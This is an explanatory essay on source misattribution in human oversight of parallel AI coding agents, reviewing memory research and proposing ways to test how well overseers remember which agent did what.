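# Remembering Which AI Agent Did What: Source Misattribution in Human Oversight

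## What source misattribution is and why it matters to an overseer

Source misattribution is a memory error in which a person remembers a statement, idea or action but assigns it to the wrong source. Many cases are harmless. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017) gives the example of praising a new restaurant to the friend who recommended it. It also lists more serious cases, in which people believe they took heart medicine when they only thought about taking it, or confess to crimes they did not commit.

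Source misattribution now matters to people who work with AI agents. An agent is a software system in which a language model turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with tools, for instance by editing files or running commands. An overseer is a person who directs agents, checks their work or answers for it. When several agents are working, an overseer often has to say which one did something, which one reported it, and which part of the work was the overseer's own.

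Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is remembering that you have come across a piece of information before, from source memory, which is remembering where it came from, such as who said it. In an example from *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, a diner remembers a dish but forgets which restaurant served it. Researchers widely accept that source tests are harder than item tests. According to Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, a rough sense of having seen a sentence before is enough to recognise it, but saying who wrote it takes a memory detailed enough to distinguish one writer from another.

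Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, described in February 2026 how he lost track of where he had made a feature while running several agents in parallel. He remembered the feature well and knew it had been working the day before, but he could not find the branch, folder or cloud machine that held it. He had been working in a temporary folder, and a crash had wiped the code. The stored session logs still contained it, and an agent could rebuild the feature from them.

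### A day with six agents

Suppose an overseer spends a day supervising six coding agents on the software of an online shop. All six run on the same model, but each is a separate agent instance, a running copy with its own task, instructions and history. Their tasks are the checkout, the search page, the stock records, the customer accounts, the test suite, and the migration of old data into a new database. The overseer reads their reports, edits their plans, and approves the actions they may not take alone. That afternoon, one of the agents changes the limit on how many connections the database accepts at once.

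A week later the shop goes down for an hour. A colleague asks which agent changed the connection limit, and who approved it.

The overseer remembers the change and remembers reading a sentence about it that seemed reasonable. Several different sequences of events could have produced that memory. The migration agent may have made the change as part of its own plan. The checkout agent may have proposed it and the migration agent carried it out, or the test-suite agent may have noticed the new limit and reported it. The approval could have come from the overseer, from a colleague covering the lunch hour, or from a standing permission that let the agent act without asking.

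### How a person works out the source

Research on source misattribution usually starts from the source monitoring framework that Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). Its central idea is that a memory has no label naming its source, so a person infers the source from the features that come to mind with the memory. This judgment is called source monitoring.

Those features include perceptual detail (a voice, a colour, a position on a screen), context such as time and place, meaning, emotion, and traces of the person's thinking at the time. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, which suggests that the story came from the radio rather than television. Similarly, if someone remembers a joke being told in a deep voice, and Chris has a deeper voice than Alex, Chris probably told it. The traces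 of thinking help people tell their own ideas from other people's. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, explain that memories of imagined events typically hold more of these traces, and less vivid perceptual and spatial detail, than memories of perceived events. The two kinds overlap, however, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking experiences.

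In the shop example, most of these features help little. Six instances of one model write in much the same style, and their reports appear as text in similar windows, so style and appearance do little to distinguish them. Context helps if the overseer remembers that the sentence appeared just before a meeting and knows which agents were reporting then. Traces of thinking might help the overseer identify the source of a plan they spent ten minutes rewriting, but will help little with an action they approved with one click.

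Johnson and Mitchell describe two ways people judge where a memory came from. People usually judge heuristically, settling quickly on a source from the features that come to mind. Sometimes they judge systematically, retrieving more information and reasoning about it. For example, a person may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then reject the memory on recalling that Frank was out of town that day. People are more likely to judge systematically when a mistake would have serious consequences. This is of limited help to the overseer, because nothing on the Tuesday marked the connection limit as important. By the time the stakes are clear, the overseer can reason only from the details they still remember.

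When overseers cannot remember enough detail to identify which agent made a change, they rely on familiarity and plausibility. An overseer who knows that the change happened may reason that the migration agent was working on the database and name that agent. This is source guessing, which means choosing a source by expectation when one cannot remember it. Such guesses will often be right, since agents mostly do their assigned work. They are wrong when an agent has acted outside its task, which is the case an investigator most needs to know about.

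People can sometimes identify a source correctly even when their memory is vague. In *The role of recollection and partial information in source monitoring*, Hicks, Marsh and Ritschel asked people to name an item's source and then say whether they remembered the episode itself or merely knew that they had met the item. A high proportion of the correct source judgments came with "know" answers. An overseer without a clear picture of the moment may therefore still pick the right agent, but it is hard to know when to trust that choice. According to the framework, the same process produces right and wrong attributions, and although false memories contain less perceptual detail on average, a single false memory can feel entirely ordinary.

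According to Johnson and Mitchell, errors are more likely when a person's attention is divided as the information arrives or as they try to recall it, when sources resemble one another, when standards of judgment are lax, or when there is too little time to judge. Poor attention harms source memory more than item memory. These findings come from laboratory memory tests, so applying them to agent supervision is an inference, but overseers of parallel agents routinely face most of the same conditions. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, cites measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about 5. It also cites earlier work in which developers often skimmed or ignored long records of what an agent had done.

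### The decisions that depend on it

The most common of these decisions is correcting an agent. Suppose the migration agent raised the connection limits, but the overseer tells the checkout agent to stop raising them. The migration agent keeps working from the assumption that led to the change, and the checkout agent may change sound work in response to an instruction about something it never did.

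Source misattribution also distorts an overseer's trust in agents, though this happens more slowly and takes longer to correct. Overseers decide how closely to check each agent based partly on what they remember of its record. When they blame a reliable agent for an unreliable one's error, the reliable agent loses freedom and the unreliable one keeps its permissions.

People who were not there learn from the incident report which agent did what. If the report names the wrong agent, investigators may open the wrong log first. What the overseer hears from colleagues in the days after the outage can also change their memory of it. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

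To disclose AI use, a person has to say which parts of a text, design or program came from an agent. The likely error is to confuse the agent's contributions with their own. This includes cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes someone else's idea for their own.

A stored log can settle the matter, as it did for Willison, but reading logs takes time, so even an overseer with good logs needs to remember sources. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh, describes a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. At 238 words a minute, the average adult speed that Long and colleagues use, reading it would take about half an hour. Few overseers will spend that long before every small correction. Most will act on what they remember and consult the log if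 they have reason to doubt their memory.

### Source, cause and responsibility

The colleague who asks which agent changed the connection limit is asking about the source of the change. People easily mistake this for a question about what caused the failure or who is responsible for it, but the three questions can have different answers.

Even if the log confirms that the migration agent made the change, the cause of the failure may lie elsewhere. The checkout agent may have passed on an estimate of customer traffic without mentioning that it covered a holiday sale. Or the overseer's own instruction may have been ambiguous, and any of the six agents would have read it the same way. Passi and Singh point out that failures in multi-agent systems can come from breakdowns in communication, as when one agent does not request information it needs or hands over an incomplete version. In such cases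 the fault lies in an exchange between two agents, even though only one performed the act. An overseer who only identifies which agent made the change might replace the migration agent with a fresh instance, leave the faulty exchange as it was, and see the same failure again.

Responsibility is a question about people and organisations, namely the overseer who approved the action, the manager who set the permissions, and the companies that deployed and built the agents. Passi and Singh warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped and that they had little power to prevent. Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share the responsibility. One can object that an approval is a commitment, and that a person who cannot judge a request is free to refuse it. The objection is weaker where refusing every doubtful request would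 halt the work, since the agents are there to save the overseer from checking each step. Either way, assigning responsibility starts with facts about source, including who approved which action and what that person had been told.

An overseer who gets the source wrong will usually get the other two answers wrong as well, because they will look for the cause in the wrong agent's history and may scrutinize the wrong person's approval. They still have to answer both of those questions after identifying the source correctly.

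### How many agents one person runs

Whether six agents is a realistic number depends on the source. Four data sets from laboratories, researchers and an analytics vendor give counts. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, in the week before 11 June 2026. It counted agents as concurrent when their work in separate threads overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers 30 days of usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of the evaluation group's technical staff produced in January 2026. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers in their own organisation, all experienced in running agents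 side by side.

| Data | People | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | Individual Codex users | 63.9% never ran two together that week |
| Johnston and colleagues | Codex users on business plans | 67.4% never ran two together that week |
| Johnston and colleagues | OpenAI's own workers | 10.7% never ran two together; 28.6% reached five or more |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code users | Peak of one or two for 84%, three for 11.4%, four or more for 4.7% |
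| METR | Seven technical staff | Average of 1.05 to 1.52 main agents for six of them, at least 2.32 for the seventh |
| Long and colleagues | 14 experienced parallel users | Three was the usual number for eight of them; personal maximums mostly from three to eight |

The METR figures are averages over the time when at least one agent was active, so they are well below the peaks in the other rows. The rows still broadly agree that most people who use coding agents run one or two. Six is an ordinary peak for a heavy user, and some run many more. Willison had six terminal windows open in November 2025, each running the same prompt on a different project. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed gave small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions. Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, describes work with 50 agents in Amazon Web Services' Kiro team, but this is an anecdote from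 one team and doesn't show common practice.

OpenAI's workers are also unrepresentative, because they have cheap access to the tool and are strongly encouraged to use it, but they may show where practice is heading. Johnston and colleagues found that the top one percent of these workers by usage recently ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, nearly 88% more than in early April. The median worker's agents ran for two and a half hours.

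The number of agents running at once understates the memory problem. When the colleague asks a week later, the overseer has to pick from all the agents they have dealt with, including those that ran one after another. Jellyfish Research found seven sessions per active day at the companies with the most parallel use and two at those with the least. Over a five-day week, that makes 35 possible sources for the first group and ten for the second, not counting subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its own task.

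Developers already report trouble keeping track. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 58% of 203 developers rated tracking changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding, although 83% said that agents reduced their workload. The developers in the Microsoft interviews sometimes lost track of which open session was working on which feature. These reports describe effort and confusion during the work, but don't show how often an overseer would name the wrong agent a week later.

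## Measuring how often people name the wrong source

Surveys and interviews can show that overseers find it hard to keep track of agents, but measuring how often they name the wrong one requires a memory test. The tester shows overseers things that agents said or did, asks which agent was responsible for each, and compares the answers with the log. The test is simple to run, but the percentage of right answers is easy to misread because some right answers are guesses.

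An overseer who guesses at random among N agents is right 1/N of the time, which is 50% with two agents, 17% with six and 5% with twenty. A score of 55% is barely better than chance with two agents, but with six it means the overseer remembers a good deal.

Source guessing can raise the score further. If the six shop agents stay within their tasks 80% of the time, an overseer who always names the agent whose task fits will score about 80% without remembering any events. People in memory experiments do guess based on what they expect. *Executive Resources and Item-Context Binding* describes one such experiment, in which people matched statements typical of a doctor or a lawyer to one of two speakers.

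A useful measure therefore has to separate remembering from guessing. The best-developed method for doing this with several speakers comes from research on stereotypes.

### The "Who said what?" test

In *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping*, Taylor, Fiske and colleagues (1978) tested whether people sort speakers by race and sex without being asked to. In their first experiment, 21 white students at Harvard's summer school heard a 15-minute recording of six men, three black and three white, planning the publicity for a play. Each man made six suggestions, and his photograph appeared on the wall as he spoke. Afterwards the students received a list of all 36 suggestions and a sheet of numbered photographs. They wrote the speaker's number beside each suggestion, guessing when they did not know.

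Taylor and colleagues counted 25.4 errors on average, where random answers would have produced 30. The students got only about 29% right, compared with 17% by chance, even though the discussion had just ended and about half of them had known the test was coming.

On average, the students attributed 12.4 suggestions to the wrong man of the right race and about 13 to a man of the other race. Each suggestion had two possible wrong answers of the same race and three of the other, so random errors would have fallen more often on the other race. To make the counts comparable, Taylor and colleagues multiplied the between-race errors by two-thirds, which reduced them to 8.7. Students who forgot which man had made a suggestion often still remembered his race. Only one student reported deliberately using race to help them remember.

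A second experiment, with 46 students and a discussion among three men and three women, found the same pattern for sex. Two other results matter for testing overseers. Students warned about the memory test made fewer errors, although the warning had made no significant difference in the first experiment. The students also credited one particularly striking woman with an average of 4.83 suggestions, compared with 3.89 to 4.57 for the other five speakers. Overseers might likewise credit or blame a conspicuous agent for other agents' work.

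AI agents could be grouped by role or by the company that built their model. If an overseer runs three agents on one company's model and three on another's, and most of the overseer's wrong answers name another agent from the right company, the overseer remembers the company but not the agent. That still helps in an investigation, because it reduces the number of logs to open first from six to three.

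Comparing errors gets harder when the sources differ in several ways at once. *Who Do We Remember?* used faces that varied by sex, race and whether they had a scar. When people chose the wrong face, it shared at least one of these features with the true speaker 91.9% of the time. This is not strong evidence of grouping, because a random wrong choice would share a feature 85.7% of the time. *Correcting for base rates in multidimensional who said what experiments* (2018) simulated more than 175,000 experiments and showed that an established correction for such base rates gives biased estimates. According to Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, the fault affects the data in a study of race and alliances with over a thousand citations. The remedy is to add up the errors for one feature at a time and only then correct them. For example, if eight agents run on two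 companies' models, four on each, an error has three possible targets within the company and four outside it, so the between-company errors need multiplying by three-quarters.

### Separating memory from guessing

Even a correctly adjusted error count reflects several processes. *Reconsidering Categorization-Related Inferences from Multicultural and Colorblind Prejudice Reduction Interventions* (Becker, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ratio of within-group to between-group errors also depends on how well people remember the statements and the individual speakers, and on how they guess. Correct answers are just as hard to interpret, because a person can pick the true speaker from memory, from knowing the speaker's group, or by luck. *Who Do We Remember?* left correct answers out of its analysis for this reason.

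Klauer and Wegener (1998), in *Unraveling social categorization in the "Who said what?" paradigm*, used a statistical model called a multinomial processing tree to separate remembering from guessing in people's answers to a memory test. Each branch of the tree is one route to an answer, such as recognising the statement, forgetting the speaker, remembering the speaker's group and then guessing within it. Each step has a probability, which they estimated by finding the values that best fit how often people gave each answer. They ran five experiments to check that the model separates these processes, and a sixth that applied it to the effects of mental load.

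One version of the test includes statements that nobody made. Participants first say whether each statement is old or new, then pick a speaker only for those they call old. Becker and colleagues, for example, showed people 12 portraits with 48 descriptions of behaviour, then gave them a surprise test on those 48 descriptions and 48 new ones. The new items make it possible to estimate guessing, because someone who calls a new statement old and names its source cannot be remembering it.

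### A test with AI and human sources

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues applied this method to AI sources in *Who—or What—Told You?* (2026). They asked 101 native German speakers aged 18 to 50, recruited online, to imagine looking things up to prepare for a pub quiz. The participants read short descriptions of six websites. Three offered content written by AI, as chatbots such as ChatGPT do, and three offered content written by people, as Wikipedia does. The researchers did not point out this division.

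The participants then read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the websites. Half the statements appeared on AI sites and half on human sites, and the researchers shuffled the pairings for each person so a statement's topic gave no clue to its source. They had picked statements that most people would not be able to judge true or false. After an unrelated task, the participants took an unannounced test on the 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each statement, they either said it was new or chose the website where they had seen it.

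| Symbol | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| D | Chance of recognising an old statement as old, or a new one as new | 0.79 |
| c | Chance of remembering the exact website, for a recognised statement | 0.01 for AI sites, 0.05 for human sites |
| d | Chance of remembering whether the site was AI- or human-authored, when the exact site is forgotten | 0.00 for AI sites, 0.12 for human sites |
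| b | Chance of guessing "old" when the statement is not recognised | 0.45 |
| a | Chance of guessing an AI site when neither site nor category is remembered | 0.51 |

People remembered the statements well and almost nothing about where they had read them. To see what this means for right and wrong answers, take a statement that appeared on an AI site. The probability that a person names the correct site is

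P(correct site) = D[c + (1 − c)(d + (1 − d)a)/3] + (1 − D)ba/3

The first part covers people who recognise the statement. They may remember the exact site (c). If they do not, they may remember that it was an AI site (d) or guess that it was one ((1 − d)a), and either way they have a one-in-three chance of picking the right site. With the estimates above, the square bracket comes to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.51/3, or 0.178, and multiplying by 0.79 gives 0.141. The second part covers people who do not recognise the statement but guess that it is old, guess that it came from an AI site and guess the right one. This adds 0.21 × 0.45 × 0.51/3, or 0.016.

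The total is about 0.16, so people named the right site for roughly 16% of the statements from AI sites. They called some of those statements new and gave no site for them. Among the statements they judged old, they named the right site about 18% of the time, while picking one of six sites at random would give 17%. The figures for human sites are slightly better, at 19% of all statements and 22% of those judged old.

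Each kind of memory affects people's answers differently, so the model can be used to estimate them separately. People called an estimated 88% of old statements and 9% of new ones old, and the difference between these rates is D. Remembering the category makes people more likely to choose any of its three sites, whereas remembering the exact site makes them more likely to choose only the correct one. For statements from AI sites, people chose the correct site about 15.7% of the time and each of the two wrong AI sites about 14.9%. This gap is small, so the estimate of c is close to zero.

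The category estimates are less certain than the others, with standard errors of 0.06 for AI sites and 0.05 for human sites. Memory for the human category was significantly above zero and memory for the AI category was not, but with standard errors this large, the difference between them could easily be due to chance. These results therefore don't show that people remember human authorship better than AI authorship.

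Metzger and colleagues also caution that participants may have ignored the sources from the start. Nobody had told them to pay attention to the websites, and they remembered the exact site almost as poorly as the category. If they did ignore the sources, the result reflects inattention and provides little evidence about how well people can remember an AI source they have noticed. The researchers plan a follow-up that makes the sources more prominent. What people attend to does affect such results. Becker and colleagues found weaker memory for the speakers' ethnic group among people they had first primed to think about individual behaviour.

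An overseer usually has more reason than a quiz player to notice the source, having given each agent its task and perhaps corrected it several times. But an overseer may have to answer a week later, about agents whose reports all look alike. So the 18% figure doesn't estimate how overseers would perform, but it does show that people can remember most of what they read and almost nothing about which AI system it came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports a similar split when people had to distinguish their own contributions from an AI's.

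### Testing one's own oversight

An overseer with stored logs can take a version of this test on their own work. A colleague or a script should prepare it so that the overseer does not see the answers. This involves drawing the same number of past statements and actions from the log for each agent, removing names, file paths and anything else that gives the agent away, and mixing in invented items that could plausibly have happened. Metzger and colleagues used one new statement for every two old ones, so a test covering six agents could have ten real items from each and 30 invented ones.

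For each item, the overseer says whether it happened and which agent was responsible, and gives their confidence as a percentage. They should name an agent even when they think the item is invented. If they can leave blanks, they will get fewer than one in six right by chance, and the usual correction for guessing will understate their memory.

The invented items test whether an overseer can recognize which actions really happened. An overseer who accepts 25 of the 30 as real is judging by what sounds plausible, so their claims to remember particular events deserve little trust. The invented items also show whether an overseer has a default answer. An overseer who attributes half of them to the migration agent is probably also naming that agent for some real actions they do not remember.

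Suppose the overseer names the right agent for 30 of the 60 real items. That is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 38 to 62%. To correct for guessing, assume that the overseer remembers the agent for a share s of the items and guesses the rest, with a 1/N chance of being right each time. The observed score p is then s + (1 − s)/N, and rearranging gives

s = (p − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N)

With p = 0.5 and N = 6, s is 0.40, which means the overseer remembered the agent for 24 items, guessed on the other 36, and got six of those right. Applying the correction to both ends of the interval gives a range for s of about 0.25 to 0.55.

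By the same formula, the Harvard students remembered the speaker for only about 15% of the suggestions.

The correction assumes that when the overseer guesses, each agent is equally likely to be the right answer. This holds even if the overseer tends to name one agent, as long as every agent supplied the same number of items, because someone who always answers "the migration agent" still gets ten of 60 right. The assumption fails when the items contain clues to their source. If the overseer can infer the agent from the subject matter half the time, they can score 30 out of 60 without remembering any sources.

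One way to measure how much the clues help is to give the same items to a colleague who knows each agent's task but has not read the reports. The proportion the colleague gets right, g, replaces 1/N in the formula. If the colleague gets 18 of 60 right, g is 0.30 and the overseer's corrected score drops from 0.40 to 0.29. Reporting a separate score for actions outside the agent's assigned task also helps, because guessing by task fails for those actions.

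The confidence ratings help show when the overseer should open the log. If the overseer was at least 90% sure of 20 answers and only 12 were right, feeling sure is a poor reason to skip the log. A quicker option is to ask for a single estimate at the end. *Remembering others' knowledge*, a study of how well people remember what a learning partner knows, asked participants what percentage of the items they thought they had remembered correctly.

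Sixty items give only a rough estimate, so an overseer who scores 50% one month and 60% the next may not have improved. Narrowing the interval to about six points either side takes around 240 items, more than most people would complete, so it is better to compare two ways of working across a team. Fitting the full tree model to one person's answers is even less realistic. Metzger and colleagues pooled more than 12,000 answers from all their participants, and their category estimates still had standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06. The version that Becker and colleagues used may suit a team better because it allows for differences between people and between items.

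After the first test, an overseer who expects another may pay more attention to which agent is speaking, as the forewarned students in the second Harvard experiment seem to have done with people. Later scores may therefore overestimate how well the overseer remembers on an ordinary day.

### Stopping the work to ask

An overseer who names the wrong agent for last week's work may have known which agent did it and since forgotten, or may never have noticed. To tell which, someone has to ask while the work is still going on.

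Researchers can measure how often people name the wrong source with a method used to study pilots, drivers and surgeons, in which they interrupt a simulation and question the operator about it. The method measures situation awareness, a person's grasp of a changing situation, which researchers usually divide into perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. Mica Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* evaluated the method. In its best-known form, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the simulation freezes without warning, the operator answers questions from memory, and researchers score the answers against what was actually happening. In a flight-simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants turned away from the displays and answered 38 questions across six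 freezes of no more than five minutes each.

In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. Of the 38 tools they found, SAGAT had the most supporting evidence. It detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Its reliability is less well established, and the reviews disagree about whether freezing the task to ask questions disturbs the work. One review found no harm in any of the 11 SAGAT studies that had looked for it. The main alternative asks questions without freezing the task, and six of 15 studies using it reported worse performance or a heavier workload.

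In the same review, most studies found no significant correlation between people's ratings of their own awareness and their scores on questions with right answers, which is a reason not to rely on self-ratings. Moens and colleagues report the explanation that such ratings reflect confidence and workload. An overseer who feels able to keep track of six agents may be no better at telling them apart than one who feels lost.

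Researchers already use freezes with people who supervise several machines. *FleetScape* (2026) used them with experienced pilots supervising fleets of drones. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) is closer to the overseer's problem, because participants answered three questions about each ground robot, five times per trial. They could earn up to 30 points, which implies two robots. A total score can still hide source errors, because a person who knows what both robots are doing but has swapped them gets the same low score as a person who knows nothing about either. To measure source misattribution, the scorer should also check whether a wrong answer about one machine would have been right about another.

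With software agents, a researcher could freeze the task by pausing every agent and blanking its window, then ask the overseer which agent is waiting for approval, which one last edited the database settings, and what the checkout agent will do next. Moens and colleagues note that freezes suit simulations better than real work, since an aircraft cannot stop while the pilot answers questions. Many coding agents can wait a few minutes without harm, although an agent in the middle of moving live data may not be safe to pause. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* lists six problems with freezes and examines eye tracking as an alternative. Eye tracking avoids interruptions, but it mainly measures perception. It can record that the overseer looked at the migration agent's report, but not whether they connected the report with that agent.

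Using both tests can help identify a remedy, because a freeze shows only what the overseer understands at the time, while a test drawn from old logs shows only what they remember later. An overseer who identifies the right agent 90% of the time during freezes but 50% of the time a week later is mostly forgetting and needs better records. If the score is already 50% during freezes, the overseer is not taking in the source, so changing how the reports appear on screen is likely to help more.

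## Remembering which agent said what

Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, showed how much similarity between sources can impair memory for the source, even when people remember the content well. Twenty-four students listened to a lab assistant say some words and imagined hearing others. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in the voice of a second assistant, and the rest in the voice of the assistant they were listening to. The experimenter chatted with each student for about three minutes, then gave a surprise test on the 30 old words and 30 new ones. For each word, the student said whether they had heard it, imagined it, or not met it before.

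| Voice the students imagined | Correctly judged old or new | Right source, for old words they recognised | Right source, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 84% | 89% | 78% |
| A second assistant's | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| The speaker's | 80% | 62% | 24% |

The last column uses the same correction as for the overseer's self-test, with two possible sources instead of six. The groups did not differ significantly in recognising the words, but those who had imagined the speaker's voice had lost most of their memory for the source. Nearly all their extra errors were claims to have heard words they had only imagined. They made this error for 44% of the imagined words, compared with 12% in the group that used their own voice. In a second experiment, with 15 women and a taped voice, accuracy fell from 75% to 64% when the imagined voice matched the speaker's. An overseer who expects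 the test-suite agent to report success, and knows exactly how it words such reports, might similarly remember a report that never arrived.

One of the two sources in that experiment was the student's own imagination, whereas an overseer usually has to choose between outside sources. Lindsay, Johnson and Kwon (1991), in *Developmental changes in memory source monitoring*, concluded that people confuse similar sources more often than dissimilar ones. As Thierry, Spence and Memon describe the results, four-year-olds were more likely than older children and adults to mix up what two similar women had said, but they did as well as everyone else when the speakers were a man and a woman.

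Making sources differ in several ways may not help everyone equally. *Aging and the Use of Perceptual and Temporal Information* (Bayen and Murnane, 1996) reports that Ferguson, Hashtroudi and Johnson suggested in 1992 that older adults use multiple distinguishing features inefficiently. If so, an older overseer might gain less than a younger one from agents that differ in both name and colour.

Similar content also causes errors. In *Illusory recollection of voices* (2004), people studied lists of related words, each list read in one of two voices. They often claimed to remember related words that nobody had spoken, and they frequently attributed them to the voice that had read the matching list. An overseer who has read thirty messages from the migration agent about the database may therefore remember it announcing the new connection limit, even if no agent did.

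The way a question reaches the overseer can also make the source harder to retrieve. *Voice Congruency Facilitates Word Recognition* (Campeanu, Craik and Alain, 2013) reports an experiment in which 16 young adults heard words in four voices, male and female, with Canadian or Chinese accents. They recognised both the words and the speakers better when they heard a word again in its original voice. A colleague who asks about the connection limit uses their own words, in an email or across a desk, so the question has none of the visual detail of the agent's window. Reopening the agents' windows before answering might bring some of that detail back, although the experiment tested voices, not the appearance of text.

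### More agents to choose from

A detail that identifies one of two agents may leave several candidates when there are six. Suppose the overseer remembers only that a message appeared on the left half of the screen. This is enough to identify the agent when two are shown side by side, but it leaves three candidates when six are shown in two columns of three.

Campeanu and colleagues suggest that this affected an earlier experiment in which hearing the original voice again did not help listeners recognise the speaker. That experiment used one man and one woman, so listeners only had to remember the speaker's sex. Campeanu and colleagues used four speakers, so their listeners had to remember both sex and accent to identify one. One yes-or-no feature can separate at most two sources, two features can separate four, and three can separate eight. An overseer therefore needs at least three such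 features to tell six agents apart, and at least five for twenty.

The number of possible mix-ups grows faster than the number of agents. Two agents form one pair that the overseer could confuse, six form 15, and twenty form 190. The overseer is less likely to confuse agents that work on unrelated things, as the search agent and the migration agent may. But each new agent makes it more likely that two agents will work on the same files or report the same kind of problem.

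An overseer who cannot name the agent may still remember, for example, that it was working on the database. *Specific and partial source memory* distinguished this kind of partial memory from memory for the exact source, and found that ageing did not affect one more than the other.

It is harder to say how steeply memory falls with each added agent. Taylor and colleagues used six speakers in both of their Harvard experiments, and Campeanu and colleagues used four throughout. Comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the number of speakers, because the materials and tests also differed.

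### Reading while doing something else

An overseer often reads one agent's report while another agent waits for approval. Troyer et al. (1999), in *Source memory and divided attention*, had people learn and later retrieve words and their sources (a voice or a position in space) while doing a second task, either tapping a finger or reacting to visual signals. Doing two tasks at once reduced accuracy more for sources than for words, and the visual task did more harm than tapping. Performance on the second task also dropped more when people were trying to retrieve a source than when they were trying to retrieve a word.

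These effects were stronger when the source was a position. That is a concern for anyone who runs six similar terminal windows and identifies each agent mainly by where its window sits. A competing visual task seems to badly damage this kind of source memory, and supervising agents involves many such tasks.

Greene, Martin and Naveh-Benjamin (2021), in *The Effects of Divided Attention at Encoding and at Retrieval*, tested memory for items and for several features of each item's source. A second task during learning harmed both, but it harmed memory for the items more, the reverse of what some other studies have found. A second task during the test harmed neither.

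The disagreement over distraction during the test may partly reflect how researchers test memory. *Investigating effects of divided attention at test on memory accessibility and precision*, from April 2026, notes that studies often find that distraction impairs performance when people have to recall material themselves. Troyer et al. and Greene and colleagues both found that a second task during learning harmed memory, so an overseer has good reason to expect worse source memory for reports read while busy. Closing everything else before answering a question about last week is less certain to help, but it is easy to try.

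### Losing the source within seconds

People can forget the source of something almost as soon as they see it. In *Rapid source forgetting across modalities*, Delooze, Guitard and colleagues (2024) showed online volunteers a colour word in black print and a coloured square, one after the other, for about a sixth of a second each. The volunteers judged whether the two matched. After 48 of these trials, the researchers unexpectedly asked them for the colour of the square.

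When the word named a different colour from the square's and the square came first, 10.5% of the volunteers answered wrongly. When the square came second, 60% did, although it had left the screen only about half a second before the question appeared. Guessing among the four colours offered would have produced 75% errors, and with 20 people in the group, the difference was not significant. Half of this group chose the colour the word had named, so they remembered a colour from the trial but attributed it to the wrong source.

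In a second experiment, the researchers asked for the word instead and found much the same pattern, with 65% errors when the word had come second and 21% when it had come first. In a third, they asked 159 volunteers which item had come first, and the answers were no better than chance. When volunteers knew that the question was coming, they made far fewer errors, 6% in the first experiment and 9% in the second. Delooze and colleagues conclude that people who see things this briefly do not automatically store where each one came from if their task does not require it.

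The matching task resembles something overseers do. Suppose the checkout agent reports that a database table has 14 columns and the stock agent reports 15. The overseer compares the numbers, sees that they differ, and asks for a check. After using both numbers to make that decision, the overseer may already be unsure which agent reported which.

The comparison has limits. An overseer looks at a report for much longer than a sixth of a second. *Attribute amnesia is greatly reduced with novel stimuli* examined a closely related effect, in which people cannot report a feature of an object they have just attended to. The effect appeared only when the wrong answers on offer were familiar, and the paper argues that it is rare in everyday life because people seldom see the same objects in exactly the same state repeatedly. Most of what agents write varies enough to avoid this problem, but routine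 status lines do not, since an overseer may read "all tests pass" from six agents many times a day.

Speech may also be less vulnerable than text to this rapid loss of source. In *Short-Term Source Amnesia Does Not Persist in Auditory Modality*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) found the loss with visual material, but not when people heard the items or when one item was visual and the other spoken. An overseer might therefore find it easier to remember which agent said what when the agents speak, at least for the first few seconds.

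### When people do remember who spoke

The strongest evidence that people can keep sources apart comes from ordinary conversation. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) brought 20 groups of three young adults into a laboratory and seated the members of each group about four feet apart. Two people talked for five minutes while the third, close enough to hear everything, played chess against a computer. They rotated until each pair had talked once. The suggested topics were music, television shows and life in Nashville.

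After a 20-minute video about astrophysics, each person took an unexpected memory test, writing down as much as they could of all three conversations, including who had said what. The researchers divided the transcripts into 13,239 "idea units", each expressing a single thought, and compared them with what people wrote.

| Role in the conversation | Share of ideas recalled | Correct speaker, when the person named one |
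|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| Addressee | 22.9% | 96.1% |
| Overhearer | 12.1% | 90.0% |

These attributions are far more accurate than those in the experiments with text or taped discussions. People named a speaker for 98% of the ideas they recalled correctly, so they did not achieve this accuracy by leaving out the speaker when they were unsure. The overhearers' 90% is especially striking because they were playing chess and had no reason to remember who said what. Of what the overhearers wrote, 92.5% matched something in the conversation, compared with 95.8% for the people who had taken part.

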